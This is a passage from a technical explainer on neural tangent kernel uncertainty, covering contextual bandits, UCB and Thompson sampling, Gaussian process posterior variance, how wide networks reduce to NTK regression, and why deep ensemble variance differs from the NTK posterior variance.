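# Neural tangent kernel uncertainty: posterior variance of wide networks and confidence bounds in sequential decisions

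## What is posterior variance, and why does a sequential decision-maker need it?

Neural tangent kernel uncertainty is a way of putting error bars on the predictions of a very wide neural network. Under suitable training, such a network behaves almost like kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts a function's value at a new point from noisy values at similar points. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which comes from the network's gradients, measures this similarity. The probabilistic form of kernel regression also gives a formula for the posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the function's value at each point after seeing the data. Ordinary network training does not provide this. Algorithms that learn by acting, in bandit problems and reinforcement learning, use the posterior variance to decide how much to experiment. Both the formula and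 the need for it predate the link to neural networks and are easier to understand without it.

### A learner that sees only what it tries

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies how to choose news articles for visitors to Yahoo!'s front page. For each visitor in turn, the algorithm shows one article from a pool of K. It chooses using a vector x of d numbers for each article, which describes the article and the visitor together. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The algorithm does not observe whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the other articles.

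This is a contextual bandit. "Bandit" refers to a slot machine, whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing, and "contextual" refers to the descriptions that the learner sees before choosing. An option with description x has expected reward f(x), where f is fixed and unknown. In the news case, f(x) is the probability of a click. In round t the learner picks one vector x_t from the K on offer and receives y_t = f(x_t) + noise, where the noise averages zero. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) note in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* that recommendation, advertising and web search all fit this pattern.

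The usual score for such a learner is its regret, the total expected reward it loses by not choosing the best option in every round:

R_T = Σ_t [f(x_t⋆) − f(x_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where x_t⋆ is the best of the K options in round t. The comparison is with a policy that knows f, and luck in the noise plays no part in it. The learner itself never finds out its regret, because it never sees f.

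A learner has sublinear regret if its average loss per round, R_T/T, goes to zero as T grows. Its average performance then approaches that of the best policy. If the regret is 2√T, the average loss is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. If the regret is linear, say 0.02T, the average loss stays at 0.02 however long the learner runs. Sublinearity is a modest requirement, since a regret of T^0.99 satisfies it even though the average loss falls only from 1 to about 0.87 over a million rounds.

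### What a point prediction leaves out

The greedy algorithm fits a model to the data so far and takes the option with the highest predicted reward, which can leave it permanently stuck on a worse option. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the classic case, in which each option gets one trial, the best option returns 0 and another returns 1. For example, if two articles have click probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, then with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 the better article gets no click on its trial and the worse one gets a click. The greedy learner then estimates 0 for the better article and 1 for the worse. Later visitors who do not click pull the second estimate down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0, so the learner never shows the better article again. In a fifth of all runs, it therefore loses an expected 0.1 per round forever. Its expected regret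 is at least 0.02 per round, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Slivkins and colleagues also explain the trap in general terms. They define a decoy as another possible reward function whose best option is suboptimal under the real f, but which agrees with f about that option's reward. A greedy learner that has settled on this option collects data that fit the decoy perfectly, so it never discovers its mistake. For finite classes of reward functions, they prove that greedy learning has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts from, exactly when no decoy exists.

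The probability of falling into the trap can be very small, and greedy learning succeeds in some contextual bandits. If f is linear and the contexts are diverse enough, the variety of visitors gives the learner enough exploration. But when the only assumption is that similar inputs have similar rewards (the Lipschitz condition), Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails on almost all instances. Kernel models rely on smoothness and have no small set of parameters to estimate, so they look closer to the Lipschitz case than to the linear one, though this is an analogy and not a theorem.

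*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows what the greedy learner lacks. A learner has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400, and action 3 five times with 2. Actions 2 and 3 have the same observed success rate, 0.4, so a point prediction doesn't distinguish them. But action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1, while action 3 may well be better, and five trials are too few to tell. Picking at random in a fixed share of rounds, a strategy known as ε-greedy, doesn't help much, because the random picks go to action 2 as often as to action 3. With many actions, most of these experiments are wasted. A sensible learner would concentrate its trials on actions uncertain enough that they might be the best, so it needs a numerical measure of uncertainty.

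### Two rules for acting on uncertainty

Let μ_t(x) be the predicted reward of option x at the start of round t, and σ_t(x) the standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option that maximises

μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x).

The exploration multiplier β_t sets how many posterior standard deviations the rule adds to each option's predicted reward. At β_t = 0 the rule is greedy. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses this notation, while *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) writes the multiplier as √β_t. The rule is the same, but the values of β_t in the two papers are not directly comparable.

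The rule controls regret if f(x) lies within β_t σ_t(x) of μ_t(x) for every option. In that case, the true reward of the best option is no higher than its upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the option the rule picked, x_t. The upper bound of x_t exceeds its true reward by at most 2β_t σ_t(x_t). So the learner can lose much in a round only if σ_t(x_t) is large, and then the observation from that round makes σ smaller. The argument depends on the assumption in the first sentence, and when that assumption holds is a separate question.

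Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and was first meant for clinical trials, uses the same information to randomize its choices. The learner draws one reward function from the posterior distribution and takes the option that is best under that function. In the three-action example, Russo and colleagues calculate that it would choose the actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each action is the best one given the data. The learner samples average rewards because sampling individual clicks would mix uncertainty that more data can reduce with noise that it cannot. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version for kernel models widens the distribution before drawing from it, by a factor that plays the same role as β_t.

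### Kernels, Gaussian processes and the kernel norm

When there are only a few separate actions, the learner can estimate its uncertainty about each one by counting its trials. In the news problem almost every vector x is new, so the learner must use evidence from similar vectors. A kernel, such as the NTK, measures how similar two inputs are. Formally, it is a symmetric function k(x, x′) for which the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i, j is at least 0 for any points x_i and real numbers c_i. A common example is the squared-exponential kernel, which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

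A Gaussian process uses a kernel k to define a probability distribution over functions f. The values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The prior mean is usually set to zero, so rewards are measured relative to a baseline.

Now suppose the learner has n observations, with inputs x_1 to x_n and a vector y of rewards, and the noise is Gaussian with variance s². Let k(x) be the vector of covariances between the new input x and the n old ones, and K_n the n-by-n matrix of covariances among the old ones (the subscript keeps it apart from K, the number of actions). Given the data, f(x) is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

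μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of past rewards, with more weight on inputs similar to x. The variance is its value before any data, k(x, x), minus the part the observations explain. The inverse matrix accounts for noise and keeps two near-identical observations from counting as independent evidence. For noise-free data, the textbook chapter *Regression* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) illustrates this step by drawing functions at random from the Gaussian process and discarding those that miss the observations. The posterior variance at x is the variance of the remaining functions' values at x. The μ_t and σ_t in the UCB rule come from applying these formulas to the t − 1 observations before round t. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) uses the same formulas with the NTK as k.

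A kernel can also be interpreted without probability, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) compares the two interpretations. Consider finite weighted sums f = Σ_i c_i k(·, x_i), where k(·, x_i) is the kernel as a function of its first argument. The squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs (i, j). These functions and the limits of their convergent sequences form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k, the space of functions that the kernel can represent. It is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with k(·, x) is f(x).

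The norm measures how complex a function is relative to that kernel. Take two inputs with k(x, x) = k(x′, x′) = 1 and k(x, x′) = 0.8. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.05. One that equals 1 at x and −1 at x′ needs a norm of at least 3.16, because it changes sharply between points with high kernel similarity. More generally, f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most ‖f‖ times the distance the kernel defines between x and x′, which here is √(1 + 1 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63. A bound ‖f‖ ≤ B, which is an assumption of many regret guarantees, therefore limits how large f can be and how fast it can vary.

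The posterior mean fits this reading unchanged. It is the kernel ridge regression estimate, the function in the RKHS that minimises the squared error on the data plus s²‖f‖². A learner can therefore use μ and σ without assuming that f was drawn from a Gaussian process. Chowdhury and Gopalan, for example, treat f as a fixed function of bounded norm and call the Gaussian process "only an aid to algorithm design".

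### One observation, then ten

The same two inputs each have variance 1 before any data, and the covariance between them is 0.8. The noise variance is 0.1. With one observation, at x′, the formula needs no matrix algebra. The variance falls to 1 − 1²/1.1 = 0.09 at x′ and to 1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.42 at x, where there are no data. Observing x′ n times is equivalent to observing it once with noise variance 0.1/n, so the variance at x becomes 1 − 0.64/(1 + 0.1/n).

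| Observations | Variance at x′ | Variance at x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One at x′ | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Ten at x′ | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Without limit at x′ | 0 | 0.36 |
| One at x′ and one at x | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Observations at x′ cannot reduce the posterior variance at x below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Under the Gaussian process, f(x) equals 0.8 f(x′) plus an independent remainder of variance 0.36, and data at x′ carry no information about the remainder. A single observation at x reduces the variance there more than any number of observations at x′.

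Posterior variance can change which action a learner chooses. Suppose the one observation at x′ gave a reward of 1. The predicted rewards are 0.91 at x′ and 0.73 at x, so a greedy learner chooses x′ again. The standard deviations are 0.30 at x′ and 0.65 at x. With β_t = 1, the upper confidence bounds are 1.21 at x′ and 1.37 at x, so the UCB rule chooses x. With any multiplier below about 0.53, it would also choose x′. Thompson sampling, without widening the posterior, would choose x about 38% of the time.

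Posterior variance depends on where the learner collected data, not on the rewards it observed, because the reward vector y does not appear in the formula for the variance. Changing the reward at x′ from 1 to −1, or to 50, would change the predictions but leave the variances in the table the same.

The posterior variance depends on which inputs are sampled but not on the rewards observed there, so one can calculate before an experiment how much a given set of observations would reduce the uncertainty. Srinivas and colleagues discuss a rule that always samples where σ is largest. This rule is provably good for learning f everywhere, but they judge it wasteful for a learner that only wants to find high rewards, because it does not use the rewards it observes. Under UCB or Thompson sampling, the rewards affect the variance only indirectly, by influencing which inputs the learner samples.

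One drawback is that the error bars don't widen when a reward contradicts the kernel. If the kernel led us to expect a reward between −2 and 2, a reward of 50 is strong evidence that the kernel or its scale is wrong, but the error bars are exactly as narrow as they would be after an expected reward. Kanagawa and colleagues make the same point about noise-free data, where a 95% interval for f(x) may not contain it 95% of the time unless f is a draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. Their remedy is to choose the kernel or its adjustable settings using the observed values, so the variance then depends on the rewards through that choice.

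## How does a wide network become a kernel machine?

The formulas for μ and σ work with any kernel. A neural network does not come with a kernel attached, but its gradients define one, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A network is a function f_θ(x) of an input x and a long list of weights θ, which training adjusts to fit data. (The subscript distinguishes it from f, the unknown reward function.) In the simplest case it has one hidden layer of m units:

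f_θ(x) = √(2/m) Σ_j v_j max(0, w_jᵀx), summed over units j = 1 to m.

Unit j has d input weights, in the vector w_j, and one output weight v_j. The function max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), sets the unit's output to zero when w_jᵀx is negative. Every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The network has width m, and the factor √(2/m) keeps the typical size of its output the same for any m.

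### A linear model in the weights

Let θ_0 be the initial weights and f_0 the function that the untrained network computes. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_0).

Here ∇f_0(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight, evaluated at θ_0. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but not in x, because the derivatives depend nonlinearly on x. It amounts to linear regression with each input replaced by one feature per weight.

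Regression of this kind needs only the inner products between feature vectors, and these define the empirical NTK:

k̂_θ(x, x′) = ∇f_θ(x)ᵀ∇f_θ(x′).

The empirical kernel is computed from a finite network with particular weights. Its value at x and x′ is large when the weight changes that raise the output at x also raise it at x′.

### What training does to the outputs

Suppose training minimises the squared error ½ Σ_i (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)² on n observations. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let τ be training time (t still counts rounds) and f_τ the network at time τ. The weights move at the rate

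dθ/dτ = −Σ_i (f_τ(x_i) − y_i) ∇f_τ(x_i).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training data, changes at the rate

df_τ(x)/dτ = −Σ_i k̂_τ(x, x_i)(f_τ(x_i) − y_i).

If the network predicts too low a reward at x_i, that error raises the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between x and x_i. Jacot and colleagues call this kernel gradient descent, and the equation is exact for a network of any width. It is hard to solve because k̂_τ depends on the weights, which change during training. In a very wide network, k̂_0 is almost the same for every random initialisation, and training barely changes it.

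### Why the kernel settles down

For the one-hidden-layer network, differentiating with respect to all the weights gives k̂_0(x, x′) as an average over the m hidden units. Unit j contributes

2 max(0, w_jᵀx) max(0, w_jᵀx′) + 2v_j² xᵀx′ · [1 if the unit is active at both inputs, otherwise 0].

These m terms are independent and identically distributed, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches a fixed expected value, with random deviations of order 1/√m. This limit is the NTK, k(x, x′), which does not depend on the random weights drawn. Jacot and colleagues prove the same for deeper networks by induction, taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. Later work by Yang, described by He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), lets all the widths grow together. For deep networks with smooth activations, *Minimax-Optimal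 Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the deviation by order 1/√m for all input pairs at once. A learner needs a uniform bound like this to use the limiting kernel at inputs it has not yet tried.

The kernel barely changes during training because a wide network can change its output substantially while moving each weight only slightly. Each output weight v_j is multiplied by √(2/m) in the output. If every v_j moves by an amount of order 1/√m in the helpful direction, each changes the output by order 1/m, and all m together change it by order one. With 10,000 units, weights with a typical initial size of 1 need to move by only about 0.01. The gradient features depend on the weights, so they barely change either. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Under some other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates, the features keep changing even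 at infinite width, so this argument does not apply.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved this for squared loss in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. The theorem requires that the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs is positive, and that the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the trained network stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation throughout training, and the empirical NTK stays within order 1/√m of its initial value.

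In November 2026, Zhu's *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* presented a computer-checked proof of the lazy-training argument, written in Lean, for two-layer tanh networks with frozen biases and explicit conditions on the width. With high probability, the squared training error falls at least as fast as ‖y‖² e^(−λ_0 τ/2), where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. Zhu also corrects the common shortcut of bounding only how far each weight moves. That bound is not enough to give the expected 1/√m linearisation error, so the proof has to bound the Euclidean length of the whole weight change.

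Experiments agree with the theory. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps and found that the narrower network's kernel grew noticeably while the wider one's stayed almost fixed. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The kernel's change during training shrank with width roughly like 1/m, faster than the theorem guarantees. The gap between the initial empirical kernel and its infinite-width limit shrinks only like 1/√m, so for a given finite network, the empirical kernel at the initial weights predicts the course of training better than the limiting kernel does. Lee and colleagues also found that the linearisation error grew with the size of the data set, which matters to a learner that adds an observation in every round.

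### Solving the equation

Once the kernel is a fixed function k, the training equation is linear. Let K_n be the kernel matrix on the n training inputs and u_τ the vector of network outputs there. Then du_τ/dτ = −K_n(u_τ − y), which has the solution

u_τ = y + e^(−K_n τ)(u_0 − y).

The matrix exponential shrinks the error along each eigenvector of K_n by the factor e^(−λτ), where λ is the eigenvalue, so training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. A very wide network therefore fits the first pattern, which is nearly constant across the images, at about 42 times the rate of the second. Stopping early leaves the slow patterns, which are often the noisier ones, mostly unfitted.

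If training continues until the errors vanish, the prediction at any input x becomes

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ K_n⁻¹ (y − u_0),

where k(x) is again the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NTK (an NTK-GP), with noise variance s² = 0 and with f_0 as the prior mean. So a wide network trained in the ordinary way does kernel regression, but it treats every reward as exact, and it starts from a random function where section one's formulas start from zero.

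Both features cause problems in a bandit. If two visitors with the same description x give rewards of 1 and 0, K_n has no inverse and no function can match both rewards. In the one-hidden-layer network above, f_0(x) has a standard deviation of 1 at every input of length 1, which is as large as the whole range of a click reward. Far from the data, the trained prediction stays close to this random value. He and colleagues split the prediction into a fixed part, k(x)ᵀK_n⁻¹y, and a random part that comes from f_0. The variance of the random part generally differs from the NTK-GP's posterior variance.

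### The ReLU kernel on unit vectors

For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the limiting kernel has an exact formula. Let x and x′ be vectors of length 1 and u = xᵀx′ the cosine of the angle between them. A random w_j makes the unit active at both inputs with probability (π − arccos u)/(2π). At an angle of 60 degrees, for example, this is one third. Following this route, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write the NTK as the sum of one term for the input weights and one for the output weights:

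NNGP(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π

NTK(u) = u(π − arccos u)/π + NNGP(u).

The untrained output f_0 is a sum of m independent random terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a draw from a Gaussian process as m grows. The covariance of this process is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The NTK is the NNGP kernel plus a term that comes from training the input weights. If training changed only the output weights, the NTK would equal the NNGP kernel.

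The last two columns of the table show how much of the prior variance at x remains after one noise-free observation at x′.

| Cosine u | Angle | NNGP(u) | NTK(u) | Variance left, NNGP | Variance left, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.609 | 0.942 | 63% | 78% |
| 0 | 90° | 0.318 | 0.318 | 90% | 97% |
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the prior mean is zero and the learner observes a reward of 1 at x′, the NTK-GP predicts 0.942/2 = 0.47 at an angle of 60 degrees from x′ and 0.16 at 90 degrees. The NNGP kernel gives 0.61 and 0.32. Training the input weights makes the network generalise less, so its posterior variance stays higher away from the data.

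The difference is largest for inputs that are very close together. Near u = 1 the factor (π − arccos u)/π falls in proportion to the angle rather than its square, so the NTK has a cusp there. Between two inputs one degree apart, a function of kernel norm 1 can change by up to 0.017 under the NNGP kernel and 0.108 under the NTK, about six times as much. Bietti and Mairal prove that the NTK's function space contains functions of norm 1 that change arbitrarily fast relative to the distance between inputs. A bound ‖f‖ ≤ B therefore restricts f less tightly under the NTK than under a smooth kernel.

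The formula splits into u plus a function that is the same at u and −u, so the only odd functions in its RKHS are linear (a function is odd if its value at −x is minus its value at x). The cube of one coordinate, for example, lies outside the RKHS. Bietti and Mairal note that adding bias terms, constants that each unit adds to its input, can remove this limitation. Jacot and colleagues prove that, with biases, the kernel matrix K_n is invertible for distinct inputs on the unit sphere, provided that the activation is not a polynomial. Without biases, the ReLU kernel matrix can be singular when the data contain many pairs of opposite vectors.

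For deeper networks, the calculation repeats layer by layer, starting from the inner product of the inputs. At each new layer, the NNGP formula turns the previous layer's covariance u into a new covariance. The previous layer's NTK, which accounts for training the lower layers, is multiplied by (π − arccos u)/π. Adding the new covariance, which accounts for training the new output weights, gives the new NTK. For two inputs with cosine 0.5, a second hidden layer raises the NNGP value from 0.609 to 0.684 and the NTK value from 0.942 to 1.351.

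In this scaling the NTK of an input of length 1 with itself equals L, the number of layers of weights, so the prior variance grows with depth. A noise variance or exploration multiplier that suits a shallow network may therefore not suit a deep one. Depth has less effect on which functions the kernel can represent. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves that on the sphere the deep and shallow ReLU kernels have the same RKHS, apart from the restriction on odd functions.

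### Adding noise and choosing the prior mean

Ordinary training gives a posterior mean for rewards without noise and for a prior mean that nobody chose. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, fix both. To allow for noise they add a penalty to the squared error:

½ Σ_i (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)² + ½ s²‖θ − θ_0‖².

In the linearised network, this is ridge regression on the gradient features. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f_0(x_i). The best weight change is Jᵀ(JJᵀ + s²I)⁻¹(y − u_0), and JJᵀ is the empirical kernel matrix. Multiplying by the gradient at a new input gives

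f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + k̂(x)ᵀ(K̂_n + s²I)⁻¹(y − u_0),

where the hats mark the empirical kernel at θ_0. The strength of the penalty is thus the noise variance in the Gaussian process. (Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues write it as β, which has nothing to do with the exploration multiplier β_t.) Repeated inputs with different rewards no longer cause trouble, because K̂_n + s²I always has an inverse.

Earlier work had used the same penalty but assumed that a network trained with it stays close to linear. The proof for unpenalised training does not carry over, because it relies on the training error falling to zero, which the penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially. They conclude that, with high probability, the network stays within a constant times (log m)^c/√m of its linearisation, at all training times and for all inputs of length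 at most 1, where c depends on the architecture. When s² is positive, the result holds even if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is zero.

The penalty pulls the weights towards θ_0, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. In the infinite-width limit, gradient flow with ordinary weight decay takes the network out of the kernel regime and ends at the zero function, whatever the data.

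To set the prior mean, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues train a shifted network, f_θ(x) − f_0(x) + μ_0(x), where μ_0 is any function the user chooses. Subtracting f_0 leaves the gradients, and therefore the kernel, unchanged, but the network now starts at μ_0. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network equals the posterior mean for prior mean μ_0 and no longer depends on the random initial weights. This requires storing a copy of the initial weights and running one more forward pass per prediction. An optimistic μ_0 would encourage exploration, and a network trained on a related task can also serve as μ_0. In a synthetic regression test, using a pre-trained network as μ_0 lowered the test error most when there were 20 or fewer training points.

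Setting the last layer's weights to zero gives a zero prior mean, but it also makes the gradients for all the lower layers vanish, so only the NNGP part of the kernel remains. Learning rates can have a similar effect. If a network uses the common scaling that puts the width m into the variance of the initial weights, a single learning rate of order 1/m for every layer leaves the first layer effectively untrained as m grows. With one hidden layer, this again leaves only the NNGP kernel. Per-layer learning rates restore the full NTK.

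On Kin8nm, a standard regression data set, the penalised network with a zero prior mean had a root-mean-square test error of 0.099, compared with 0.788 for a wide network without the penalty and 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks. A Gaussian process with a conventional Matérn kernel, approximated with 200 inducing points, had a lower error, 0.075. The penalty makes wide networks much more usable for noisy data, but this comparison gives no reason to prefer the NTK to a conventional kernel.

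### How fast the limit arrives

The theorems above give an approximation error of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, but leave the constants unspecified, so a learner can't use them to work out how large the error is for a network of 1,000 units. Recent work measures the gap between the network's outputs and the Gaussian process in Wasserstein distance. In its quadratic form, this distance is the smallest root-mean-square difference between two random quantities over all ways of pairing them.

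Most of these results concern untrained networks. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, compare a dozen of them. For a fixed finite set of inputs, the best rate is 1/m if the kernel matrix is non-degenerate, and 1/√m without that condition. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives rates for more general weight distributions, with explicit dependence on the hyperparameters. However, the constants in bounds for finite sets usually grow with the number of inputs n. In one case Wiederhold and colleagues work out, the bound is of order √(n/m), so it is informative only when the width m exceeds n. They also prove a rate of 1/√m for the largest error over a compact region, but only for one hidden layer and polynomial activations, which excludes ReLU.

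For trained networks of width m, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance by order √((log m)/m). They also trained 10,000 networks on a single data point at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and found that the distance fell as the width grew. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and bounded smooth activations, and applies to one test input at a time. One term in the bound grows with the eighth power of training time, but it is negligible at large enough widths as long as training time grows no faster than a power of m.

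The main term in the bound is also divided by the cube of the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue. This is the largest obstacle for sequential decisions, because a learner that has found a good option keeps choosing similar inputs, which makes that eigenvalue small. The theorem excludes ReLU, but the ReLU kernel shows the size of the effect. For two perpendicular inputs the smallest eigenvalue is 1.68, so dividing by its cube multiplies the term by about 0.2. For two inputs one degree apart it is 0.0059, and the factor is about 5 million. Kernels from smooth activations lack the ReLU kernel's cusp, so the eigenvalue for such close inputs is even smaller.

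For deep networks with smooth activations, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* connects both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent at finite width to kernel gradient descent with the limiting NTK. Like the other results for trained networks, it concerns ordinary regression. In a bandit problem, the learner uses its own predictions to choose which inputs enter the data, and the approximation must hold for every option in all T rounds, so proofs of regret bounds require much larger widths.

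## Do trained networks express the NTK posterior variance?

Given the right penalty and prior mean, gradient descent on a wide network converges to the posterior mean of the NTK-GP, but this mean doesn't include an estimate of uncertainty. A common way to get one is to train a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the network started from different random initializations, and use the variance of their predictions. Under standard training, this variance differs from the posterior variance σ²(x), even at infinite width.

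### The variance across random starts

Let a(x) = K_n⁻¹k(x) be the weights that the kernel gives to the n observations when it predicts at x. In this notation, the fixed and random parts of a fully trained network's prediction are the two terms of

f_∞(x) = a(x)ᵀy + [f_0(x) − a(x)ᵀu_0].

The bracket is the initial output at x minus the kernel's prediction of it from the initial outputs u_0 at the training inputs. Write q for the NNGP kernel, the covariance of f_0 across random starts, with q(x) and Q_n defined like k(x) and K_n. The variance of the bracket is

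q(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀq(x) + a(x)ᵀQ_n a(x).

The posterior variance of the NTK-GP without noise is k(x, x) − a(x)ᵀk(x). The ensemble's variance uses the same weights a(x), which come from the NTK, but takes its covariances from the NNGP kernel. He and colleagues, building on work by Lee and colleagues, explain that the ensemble's variance cannot be interpreted as a Gaussian process posterior variance unless one kernel is a multiple of the other.

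The one-hidden-layer ReLU kernels from the previous section illustrate the gap between the NTK posterior variance and the variance across trained networks. With one noiseless observation at x′ and a new input x at 60 degrees from it (u = 0.5), the NTK values are k(x, x) = 2 and k(x, x′) = 0.942, and the corresponding NNGP values are 1 and 0.609. The weight on the observation is 0.942/2 = 0.471. The posterior variance is 2 − 0.471 × 0.942 = 1.56, while the variance across trained networks is 1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 + 0.471² = 0.65.

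This difference can change a decision. If the reward at x′ was 1, both methods predict 0.47 at x, and 1 at x′ with no uncertainty. The β_t above which the UCB rule selects x is 0.42 with the posterior standard deviation and 0.66 with the ensemble's.

| Angle between x and x′ | NTK-GP posterior variance | Variance across trained networks | Variance if only the last layer trains | Posterior divided by ensemble |
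|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.0117 | 0.00031 | 0.00030 | 38 |
| 10° | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 5.6 |
| 60° | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| 90° | 1.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| 180° | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two variances do not differ by a constant factor, because their ratio ranges from 2 far from the data to 38 one degree away from it. The ratio is largest near inputs the learner has already tried, where it makes most of its later choices.

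The ensemble's variance never exceeds the NTK posterior variance. The posterior variance is k(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀk(x) + a(x)ᵀK_n a(x), where k is the NTK. We can split k into q and k − q, the part that comes from training the layers below the last. The posterior variance is then the ensemble's variance plus the same expression with k − q in place of k. This second term is the variance of a random function, so it can't be negative. In the example it is 0.91.

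If training changes only the last layer, the variance across trained networks is the posterior variance for the NNGP kernel, not the NTK. It cannot exceed the ensemble's variance, because it uses the weights that best predict f_0(x) from u_0, while the ensemble uses the NTK's weights. He et al. prove both inequalities for full covariance matrices, with and without noise.

### Does the variance vanish in an infinitely wide network?

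*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) states that under NTK theory, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their random start, so an ensemble of them has no disagreement. The formula above contradicts this for networks that start from a random function, because f_0 stays random as m grows, even though the kernel and the weights a(x) become deterministic. The 0.65 in the example is already the infinite-width value.

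The claim fits Kirsch's hypothesis that a wide network averages over its units much as an ensemble averages over its members. Averaging M independent networks divides the variance by M, and Kirsch shows in theory and in experiments that large ensembles agree with one another for this reason. But a one-hidden-layer network with m units can be split into M smaller networks, and with the factor √(2/m) its output is the sum of their outputs divided by √M rather than M, which leaves the variance unchanged. Kirsch also found that wider networks disagreed less when classifying handwritten digits, but the squared-loss formula does not cover those experiments, and Kirsch calls the connection between NTK theory and implicit averaging speculative.

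The claim does hold for networks whose initial output is zero everywhere. The bracket is then zero, so every infinitely wide member ends at a(x)ᵀy. The shifted network of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues has this property when the prior mean is zero. A learner that uses it gets a less noisy mean but can no longer get error bars by training several copies.

At finite width, some variance remains because the empirical kernel still differs between random initializations. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that the variance term from the initial function survives at infinite width, while the terms that involve the random kernel shrink like 1/m. If the initial output is zero, only the term from kernel noise alone remains. This term is a poor substitute for posterior variance because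 it is quadratic in the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the term by 100, and if every reward so far is zero, the term is zero everywhere, including at inputs unlike any the learner has tried.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) reach a similar conclusion for random-feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer trains. They consider models that start at zero and have more features than data points, and prove that the variance among them is the expected squared difference between a finite model and its infinite-width counterpart. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, and in general it has no Bayesian or frequentist interpretation as uncertainty. Earlier analyses found a variance proportional to that of a Gaussian process,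 but they assumed Gaussian features. ReLU features violate this assumption because, when there are fewer input dimensions than data points, the values of wᵀx at the data determine the weights w, and therefore the feature's value everywhere else.

### Adding the missing variance

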